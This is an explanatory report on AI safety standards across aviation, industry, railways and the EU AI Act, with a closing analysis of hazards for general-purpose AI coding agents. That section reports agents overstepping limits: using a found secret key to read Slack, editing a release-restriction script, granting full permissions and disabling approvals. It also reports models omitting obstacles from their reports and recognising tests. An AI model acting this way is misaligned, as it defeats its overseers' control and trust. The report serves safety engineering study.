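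The last step is to check the implementation. The aircraft's computer may store the model's weights less precisely than the training computer did. If the trained model gives an image a score of 0.503 and the threshold for reporting a runway is 0.5, a small rounding error could lower the score to 0.498, and the model would no longer report a runway. DO-178 still applies to the software that runs the model, and its hardware counterpart still applies to the electronics. But Bezzecchi and colleagues say that neither standard can show that the implemented model behaves like the trained one. Engineers have to check this after integrating the parts.

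Instead of tracing each requirement to lines of code, developers keep a record that links the requirements to the datasets, training runs, exact model version and test results. If a camera-based system misses a runway, investigators can use this record to look for gaps in the data. Under DO-178, reviewers also trace the code back to the requirements to check that the program does nothing the requirements don't call for. Nobody can do this with a model's weights, so developers have to find unintended behaviour by testing or contain it with other equipment.

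### EASA and the FAA

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in March 2024. The guidance and the committee's draft share many ideas, including "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. EASA also accepts only offline supervised learning for now, and it accepts no learned components at levels A or B. A network gets no reduction in its assurance level for being a small part of a larger system.

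EASA also classifies applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 applications assist a person, Level 2 applications work with one as a team, and Level 3 applications have more autonomy. The guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. Unlike the committee's first issue, it deals with human factors. It requires developers to explain the model's output to its users in a form they can act on, and to record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

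The EU's AI Act requires EASA to turn such guidance into rules, a task EASA calls RMT.0742. EASA worried that ED-324 would not be ready in time to support these rules. It published its first proposal for consultation in November 2025, before the committee had finished ED-324. Meanwhile, EASA has dealt with individual applications through special conditions.

The FAA started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function because the risk was low. The function is Level D, and the pilots can ignore its advice. The company described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance with the existing regulations.

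The FAA's main reservation about ED-324 is that it concentrates on the development process rather than the model that will fly. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and how much a small change in the input affects that output. Thomas and Holloway made a similar objection to DO-178B in 2005, but this one comes from a regulator.

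Testing can contribute a lot at Level C, where demonstrating the target for a major failure takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, compared with 3 billion for a catastrophic failure. The limit on assurance levels therefore restricts machine learning roughly to functions for which such testing is still feasible, but it also excludes those for which a proven method would be most valuable. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify uses such as autonomous flight control.

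### ISO/IEC TR 5469: three uses of AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses of AI in industry. AI can perform a safety function, such as stopping a press when a camera system recognises a hand. A conventional safety function can protect people from a machine that AI controls. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function, for example to write code for an emergency shutdown system.

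TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may still treat it as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

ISO/IEC sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can show that it complies with functional safety standards:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review it under existing standards. A short list of readable rules would probably qualify.
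- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to achieve them.
- **Class III:** Engineers cannot identify suitable properties and methods.

A second scale describes how the AI could affect safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically, as with some diagnostic functions |
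| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The press camera would be A1. If it uses a neural network, it is at best Class II. The engineers would then consider three stages in turn: acquiring data, deriving a model from it and producing an output. At each stage they would choose the properties they need and set acceptance criteria. The criteria might cover how many images show gloved hands, how often the model misses a hand, and how long the system takes to send the stop signal.

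### From report to requirements

TR 5469's planned successor is a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. BSI says that a joint group from ISO and IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional safety subcommittee is writing it. It has three parts:

| Part | Content | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
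| 3 | Examples | Committee draft, comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

The date for Part 3 comes from its ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The entries for Parts 1 and 2 are older, so the status of both parts has probably changed since. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) still describes the series as under development.

The delay also affects the third edition of IEC 61508. The draft of Part 1 that went out for comment applies the standard to Class I software, but to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although engineers can still use SILs for the hardware that runs it. Voting on the new edition is over, so it may come out before TS 22440, which it relies on.

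### Conventional protection around an AI-controlled machine

Putting conventional protection around a learned component avoids most of the difficulty, because the component does not have to be safe by itself. IEC's overview of techniques, IEC (2000), described this idea long before modern machine learning. It calls the protection a "safety bag", a monitor that runs on an independent computer and has its own specification. The monitor has to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, but not that they are correct.

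Suppose that a neural network steers a warehouse vehicle at 2 metres per second. A laser scanner with conventional logic stops the vehicle if anything is too close in front. The scanner and brakes take half a second to respond, and the vehicle then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs this much room to stop:

(2 × 0.5) + 2² / (2 × 2) = 2 metres

The scanner must therefore react to anything within 2 metres, plus a margin for measurement errors. If this safety function meets SIL 2, it has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The vehicle can hit someone only if the network steers towards them while the protection is not working. Even if the network steered towards someone every day, the owner could expect less than one such collision in a million hours, without knowing how the network works.

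That calculation holds only if the protection is independent of the network and covers every way the vehicle could cause harm. If the network often steers the vehicle too close to people, the scanner will constantly stop it, which gives staff a reason to switch the scanner off.

Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, have no simple safe state because they cannot just stop. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the controls, partly so that a pilot could still fly normally if some control surfaces stopped working. A monitor for such a network would have to determine which commands were safe for the particular damage.

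Ladkin uses the F-15 to argue that TR 5469's description of AI is too narrow. ISO/IEC describes a model that contains knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. In the F-15, the learned part helped to produce commands for the controls, and the results came back through the sensors. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's reasoning does not automatically apply to such systems. But ISO/IEC gives prediction only as an example of an output, and Ladkin did not examine others.

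### AI used to develop safety functions

AI that helps engineers write software can introduce mistakes into the finished machine, even though the AI does not run there. European railway engineers have written the most specific advice on this so far, in a draft amendment to EN 50716, the current railway software standard. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of the draft, which CENELEC sent to its members in April 2026 and expects to publish in April 2027.

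The amendment covers generative AI that writes code, test cases or documentation. Many of these tools run in the cloud on models that the supplier keeps changing, so a railway company might be unable to reproduce its results a few years later. CENELEC advises companies to record the versions of the tool, its model and its data, and to consider keeping local copies.

AI coding tools can undermine the independent checking that DO-178 requires. If engineers use the same AI model to write a program and its tests, both may contain the same misreading of a requirement, even if two people supervised the work.

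### What IEC 61508 advises against

Engineers often repeat the claim that IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, as in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) go further in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, saying that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures.

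The claim comes from one row of the software architecture table in Part 3. In IEC (1997), the late draft quoted earlier, the row's full title is "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The neighbouring rows mostly list other ways to keep a system working after a fault, such as returning to an earlier state.

IEC's overview of techniques says the row covers AI-based systems that would predict faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. The two works it cites date from 1986 and 1989, and the second is a textbook on expert systems, which apply rules written by people. The row therefore concerns AI that repairs a safety system while it is running, not a neural network that performs the safety function, such as recognising a hand in a press. Developers may still use the technique if the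 assessor accepts their reasons.

The claim is still roughly right in practice. Developers of a SIL 3 function would struggle to apply many of the other recommended techniques to a neural network, such as analysing its code without running it. Ladkin says IEC 61508's techniques cannot handle software whose internal workings cannot be analysed, but that standard methods mostly work for older, rule-based AI. Deleting the row would not remove the obstacle for neural networks, because engineers would still lack evidence to offer an assessor.

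The railway standard has a table row that covers AI and machine learning in general. The draft amendment leaves that row's recommendations unchanged and explains that the table applies to software that runs on the railway, not to development tools. CENELEC lists four problems that it is not confident anyone can solve with current techniques or those in development. Engineers have to show that the training data are complete enough, verify a program whose structure they cannot analyse, check that it has learned the right function, and deal with small input changes that can cause a model to produce wrong outputs.

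### Railway targets and model accuracy

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train maker Alstom say that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. On the Copenhagen Metro, SIL 4 applies to the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, and to train speed control. The Alstom team contrasts targets such as SIL 4's 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour with the typical accuracy target of 80% to 99% for AI models.

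Accuracy is the proportion of test inputs a model gets right, whereas the railway target is the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Converting one into the other requires several more facts.

Suppose a camera on a train takes ten pictures a second and a model checks them for obstacles on the track. At 99% accuracy, the model gets about 360 pictures an hour wrong. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the track is nearly always clear and there is no obstacle to miss. But if only 1% of the test pictures contain an obstacle, a useless model that always reports a clear track would also be 99% accurate.

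We therefore assume that the model misses 1% of the pictures that contain an obstacle. An obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours and stays in view for five seconds, or 50 pictures, before it is too late to brake. The train brakes if the model reports an obstacle in at least half of those 50 pictures.

If the errors are independent, the chance of missing more than half the pictures is about 10⁻³⁸, so the train would practically never hit an obstacle because of the model. But the pictures all show the same object in the same light, and a model that fails to recognise a fallen tree in one will probably fail in the next. In the worst case, it misses all 50 pictures of one obstacle in every hundred. The rate of dangerous failures is then:

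1/10,000 obstacles per hour × 1/100 missed = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is a hundred times the maximum SIL 4 allows. A system with the same accuracy per picture can therefore be far better than SIL 4 requires or far worse, depending on how often its errors occur together.

To reach 10⁻⁹ an hour in this example, the system could miss no more than one obstacle in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require it to detect about 300,000 different obstacles without a miss, and 50 pictures of the same tree would count as one obstacle. Railways have few recordings of real obstacles, so most of this evidence would have to come from staged tests or simulation. The Alstom team is therefore right that current models fall short of SIL 4 requirements, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to establish this.

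The team proposes several ways to close the gap, including networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. If a network's score can change by at most twice the size of a change in the input, and the score for one picture is 0.4 above the threshold, then no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse the answer. A train could slow down or alert a person whenever this margin is too small. The guarantee covers small disturbances, such as noise, but the original answer may still be wrong. The team also warns that methods for explaining a network's decisions after training may misrepresent how it reached them. For safety work, they currently trust only explanations from models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, and they cite a 1991 expert system for railway interlocking as an example.

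## Technical standards for the European Union's AI Act

The committees writing AI standards for aircraft and industrial equipment have mostly set their own target dates. For the EU's AI Act, legislators wrote the requirements first, and the European Commission gave the standards bodies a deadline for supplying the technical detail. The standards bodies missed the deadline, and the EU then postponed the parts of the law that depended on their standards.

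### What the Act leaves to standards

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Examples in Euronews (2025) include systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a machine can also be high-risk.

The requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not say what level is appropriate. EU product law has left such details to harmonised standards since 1985. As under other EU product laws, providers (the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems or have them developed) get a presumption of conformity if they follow a standard cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it is then up to the authorities to prove that a system does not comply. An annex to each cited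 standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Eight concern the AI system: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management and the procedure for assessing conformity.

Providers that don't use a standard have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. The list of harmonised standards for the EU's machinery law had 529 entries when *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) counted them, while the list for the AI Act started empty.

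### Five years to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. But the EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so the drafters spent the first year working from a bill that was still changing. The Commission replaced its request in 2025 to match the final text. CEN-CENELEC slides from 2024 already listed 2026 as the publication date for the standards on risk management, trustworthiness and data.

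Adopting existing international standards would have been quicker, and JTC 21 did this for basic terminology. But it declined to work jointly with ISO and IEC on risk management and trustworthiness because of what the trade union confederation ETUC (2024) called "the specificities of the European context". The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement, because it found that the standard's idea of risk and overall purpose differed from the Act's.

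ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The Act and IEC 61508 both define it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A bank could rate its lending model as low-risk under the first definition because the model rarely approved bad loans, even if it turned down thousands of people who would have repaid.

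In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then a formal vote by the national standards bodies. The two organisations decided to skip the vote if the enquiry had a positive result. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to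 have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The law firm CMS reported that several members of the committee feared the changes would undermine consensus. Outsiders also lose influence, because if a draft passes the enquiry and skips the vote, the committee will leave any comments for the next version. A consumer group could point out a serious gap and the Commission could still cite the standard without a fix, unless it found the gap in its own review.

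EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and it takes legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. It covers how a provider organises its work and sets no accuracy requirement for products such as CV screeners. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published documents include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but the standards on risk management and trustworthiness are still drafts.

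### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its proposal, they would have taken effect some months after standards and other support became available, with a final date in case these were late. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and fixed the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
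|---|---|---|
| Standalone, such as a CV screener | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as machines | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change became law on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the original date for standalone systems. In the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), legislators wrote that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems were late.

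Fixed dates let companies plan, and slow drafting can no longer postpone the law. But if the remaining standards are late again, the requirements will apply without them. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a fallback. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that it found unsatisfactory.

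### The dispute over who drafts

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies" and that big technology firms were overrepresented.

Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's online platform gives the national body that appointed each member but not the member's employer. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts.

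That figure does little to settle the argument. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on the members' platform, so the public cannot see how many people answered or who counted as independent. Consultants might have been included as independent, for example, and one of the campaigners' demands was that consultants name their clients. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes a lot of time and a large company can pay someone to do it.

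EU law recognises four organisations that represent other interests in standardisation, and all of them follow JTC 21:

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU funding a year, for all its standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
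| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly monitors | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | Leads a task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

These roles are more than token, although one of the four organisations, Small Business Standards, itself represents companies. Critics quoted in *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* object that the four organisations have no votes and far fewer resources than corporate participants. The Commission accepts that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it hard for them to contribute.

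The campaigners also argued on legal grounds that standards should be drafted more openly, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes. They relied on the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the ones requested in that case. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents among participants, and their code of conduct restricts people from revealing who else took part.

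The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It added that its expert groups do not admit people with a conflict of interest, and that applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, and to a website and newsletter that they said went beyond usual practice for other standards.

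The point about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to copy all the expert-group rules, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since publishing them would not exclude anyone. In her decision of 25 November, given in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

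### Fundamental rights as a hazard

The standards have to cover fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as health and physical safety. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory says this is the first time the EU has used standards for this purpose.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* summarises the draft on risk management, which takes its steps from product safety. Providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. These steps make sense for software that screens CVs. One hazard is that it rejects qualified applicants with disabilities, perhaps because it marks them down for gaps in employment. Possible controls include removing information about those gaps or having a person review rejections.

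Evaluating the risk is harder. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. IEC 61508 also leaves others to decide what risk is tolerable, but a plant owner can express that risk in deaths per year and compare it with figures that regulators have accepted before. There is no such figure for wrongful rejections, and no common unit for comparing them with breaches of privacy.

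### What a testable accuracy clause would need

The Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Standards should also avoid interpreting the law.

A clause saying that a CV screener must be "accurate enough for its purpose" would fail, because two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. A testable version would have to settle at least the following, and we have made up the answers for illustration:

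| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What is the right result? | Two recruiters judge each application separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Which cases go into the test? | 1,000 qualified applicants for the kinds of job the provider has named, none of them in the training data |
| What does the tester measure? | The proportion of these applicants whom the system rejects |
| What is the limit? | Less than 5%, with 95% confidence |
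| When does the provider repeat the test? | After every change to the model |

Suppose that the system rejects 35 of the 1,000, or 3.5%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about:

0.035 + 1.645 × √(0.035 × 0.965 / 1,000) = 0.045, or 4.5%

The system passes. Now suppose that 100 of the applicants have a disability and that the system rejected 8 of them (8%), compared with 27 of the other 900 (3%). With so few disabled applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 10.4 percentage points, so the test can't rule out either equal treatment or a very large disadvantage. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points either way would take about 1,000 disabled applicants. Few providers will have that many, and providers would also need to know which applicants are disabled, which is sensitive information.

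The drafters would also have to decide what equal treatment means. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified, and 25 of 100 in another. A system that selects exactly the qualified people makes no errors in either group, but it selects the first group at twice the rate of the second. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to reject qualified people in the first group or accept unqualified people in the second. This system would meet a clause requiring equal error rates, but might not meet one based on selection rates.

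Choosing between these measures means taking a position on what counts as discrimination, which is normally a matter for legislators and courts. Under the checklist, however, drafters are supposed to avoid both arbitrary choices and legal interpretation. They could let each provider choose the measure and the limit, as long as it records its reasons. Anyone could then repeat the test, but providers would be setting their own pass marks. The recruiters' judgements are another weakness, because if the recruiters undervalue disabled applicants, a system that copies them will score better.

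All of this is easier for a camera that stops a press when it detects a hand, because people agree on what a hand is and the acceptable rate of misses follows from the risk of injury. Standards for particular uses could set limits in such cases, but JTC 21's general standards have to cover both these cameras and software that screens CVs.

### General-purpose models

JTC 21's standards do not cover general-purpose models, which the Act regulates according to their capabilities instead of their intended use. Since August 2025 providers of these models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that the Act classifies as capable of large-scale harm must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

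For now, providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, endorsed by the Commission, to help show that they meet these duties. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

Some of the code is no more precise than the Act. Commitment 8 requires providers to divide up responsibility for managing systemic risk, give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers companies a legal analysis and a checklist for interpreting this, based on practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on dividing responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, because that part most needed clarifying. The commitment would have trouble passing the Commission's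 review as a harmonised standard because, under the review criteria, requirements should apply to the product rather than to a company's competence or resources.

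## Hazard analysis and failure targets for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act does not prescribe a method for assessing the systemic risks of general-purpose models. One candidate is the safety lifecycle from IEC 61508, which starts with the system's boundary and hazards, then moves on to safety functions, targets and evidence.

To try this on a system with no fixed function, suppose a large software company gives an AI agent access to its source code and servers. The agent combines a general-purpose model with a program that carries out the model's commands. Staff give it a million tasks a day, from fixing bugs to clearing disk space, and nobody has written down everything they might ask for.

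### Boundary and hazards

A model can't affect a server by itself, so the boundary of the hazard analysis has to include the program that runs its commands, the passwords and access keys it can use, the servers, and the staff who approve its work. It should also include the supplier, who can replace the model at any time. Existing techniques are enough to draw this boundary, though it must be done carefully.

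Listing the hazards is harder. Some are obvious, such as the agent deleting customer data or installing faulty code. OpenAI found less obvious ones while preparing the September 2026 system card, a report on safety testing, for its model GPT-6 Astra. It had the new model redo the last turn of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, while another model simulated the responses from the company's systems. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases in which the agent did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

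One user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice. The agent found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted an urgent release, and the agent edited the script that restricted releases to the main version of the code. When a third asked for a helper program to watch for failed checks, the agent gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

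The heading "the agent exceeds its authority" would cover all of these but is too vague to design against, and a list of every way the agent could do it would never end. A HAZOP would not help much, because guide words such as "more" mean little for an agent that is supposed to do whatever staff ask. Car developers also face unknown scenarios, but a car can only steer, accelerate and brake, whereas the agent can run any command.

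Existing tests for AI models mostly avoid this problem by checking for hazards that somebody has already listed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests. Of these, 170 covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 searched for new examples of expected risks. Five covered problems that machine learning researchers had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

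### Leveson's STPA

Nancy Leveson developed a different kind of hazard analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The 737 MAX crashes are an example, because the MCAS software met its requirements.

STPA has four steps, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes from the method's handbook. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback those controllers receive. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, and finally for the scenarios that could cause them.

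Suppose that staff ask the agent to free disk space by deleting old copies of a customer database. The agent is the controller, and its control action is to delete a copy. Its feedback comes from an inventory that shows which copies other programs are using. STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The agent keeps a copy that the company is legally obliged to erase |
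| Taken when it causes a hazard | The agent deletes a copy that a live service is using |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old copy before the new one is complete |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops halfway, leaving a damaged copy that looks usable |

The event in the second row could happen if a service switches to one of the copies on Monday but the inventory updates only on Sundays. On Tuesday the agent reads in the inventory that nobody is using the copy and deletes it. The inventory updated on schedule, the agent followed it and the storage system carried out the command, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. The analysis leads to a requirement that the storage system refuse to delete any copy that a program has read in the past 30 days.

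The staff form a second control loop around the first, controlling the agent through instructions and approvals. Much of their feedback is the agent's own report of what it did, which can also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

STPA suits the agent better than HAZOP does because it starts from losses, and a company can write a short list of those, such as losing data, exposing data or harming outsiders. But the list of control actions is open-ended for an agent that can run any command, and STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is.

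Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that it can identify causes of accidents that less structured methods may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers carry out STPA. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with errors unresolved, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. All of these concern the software and people around the model, where engineers can write a firm requirement for each hazard. Finding more causes is useful, but it isn't yet evidence that STPA reduces accidents.

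### Khlaaf's argument for operating limits

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks hazard analysis should begin by restricting what the system is for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods.

Khlaaf complains that "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values, is a system requirement rather than a safety requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system might cause even when it does what they want. For an automated car, a system requirement might be to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

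Khlaaf also objects to using failure modes and effects analysis on models, because the method looks for defects in single parts, but many of a model's failures emerge from the whole system. Techniques for building reliable software also transfer poorly, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

The proposed remedy is to give AI systems an operational design domain, as automated cars have. It would cover the field of application, the people involved, how data enters and leaves the system, the groups the system might treat unfairly and the assets at risk. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular rules rather than trying to certify a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf thinks trying to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task is equally unproductive, and wants a separate risk assessment for each intended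 use.

This is good advice for the company in our example. It could limit the agent to a test copy of its systems and a few kinds of task, which would shorten the list of hazards. The supplier has a harder job because it sells the same model to hospitals, banks and any other paying customer. Khlaaf's sample list of application fields has 17 entries, and each would contain many separate uses. The limits also need enforcing, since a model that can run any command may be able to leave its domain.

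A defined domain does not provide a failure rate either. Khlaaf ranks each hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability, but leaves estimating that probability to future research.

### A block on irreversible actions

The lifecycle works well for a conventional program that controls the agent's irreversible actions. Suppose every deletion has to go through a small program on a separate computer. The program deletes data only if a backup exists, a named employee has approved that particular deletion, and 24 hours have passed since the approval. Those conditions have eight possible combinations, only one of which allows the deletion. Engineers can test all eight and prove the logic is right without knowing anything about the model.

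They can also set a target. Assume that the agent wrongly tries to delete something vital once a day and that the company tolerates one such loss in 100 years. Attempts are so frequent that any dangerous failure of the block would soon lead to a loss, so the highest acceptable failure rate is:

1 / (100 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is within SIL 1, though close to the border with SIL 2.

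The block has to be independent of the agent. The release script was also a safeguard, but the agent, GPT-6 Astra, was able to edit it. The company must therefore run the block where the agent has no access, and ensure that none of the agent's keys work directly on the storage. It must also keep approval requests rare enough for staff to read each one before agreeing.

A simple rule can detect a deletion, but not a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of new code, or private data inside a file that the agent has a good reason to send. For those hazards, the company has to rely on the model itself, or on other software that is just as hard to specify.

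### One catastrophe in 100 years

With a million tasks a day and one catastrophic act tolerated in 100 years, the model may commit such an act no more than once in:

1,000,000 × 365 × 100 = 3.65 × 10¹⁰ tasks

By the rule of three used earlier for software, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three times as many representative tasks, or 1.1 × 10¹¹, all without a catastrophe. At a million tasks a day, the test would take about 300 years.

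Testing the block by operation alone would take just as long, since it has the same failure target. But engineers have a specification for the block, "delete only if all three conditions hold", so they can inspect it, prove its logic and test every combination of conditions. The model has no equivalent specification. The instruction to be helpful and cause no harm doesn't tell a tester which of two code changes is correct.

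OpenAI's simulation gives an idea of the gap. The 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks are a rate of about one in 1,600, which would be 630 a day at our company. These were not catastrophes, so we can't compare that rate directly with the target. OpenAI also has a higher grade, for actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's interests, and no task reached it. But with a sample of this size, we can only conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 18,000, which would still allow up to 55 a day.

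A test of this size can show that one model is better than another. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 serious flags on the same tasks, more than twice as many as its successor. This comparison helps a company choose between the models, but it doesn't show that either is safe enough.

Even 1.1 × 10¹¹ successful tasks would count as evidence only if the model and its use stayed the same. OpenAI had published the GPT-6 Astra card by 9 September 2026 and released the card for its successor on 17 November, ten weeks later. In that time our company would complete about 70 million tasks, less than a thousandth of the number required, and would then have to start again with the new model. The way people use the models can also change. OpenAI attributed one difference between its measurements for successive models to a shift in the conversations.

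The calculation also treats every task as an independent trial, but a model that handles a million tasks a day has the same weaknesses in all of them. If a common type of document leads the model to make a dangerous mistake, thousands of tasks may go wrong in the same hour.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can apparently learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. A relay behaves the same way on a test bench as in a chemical plant, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests only because engineers had programmed them to.

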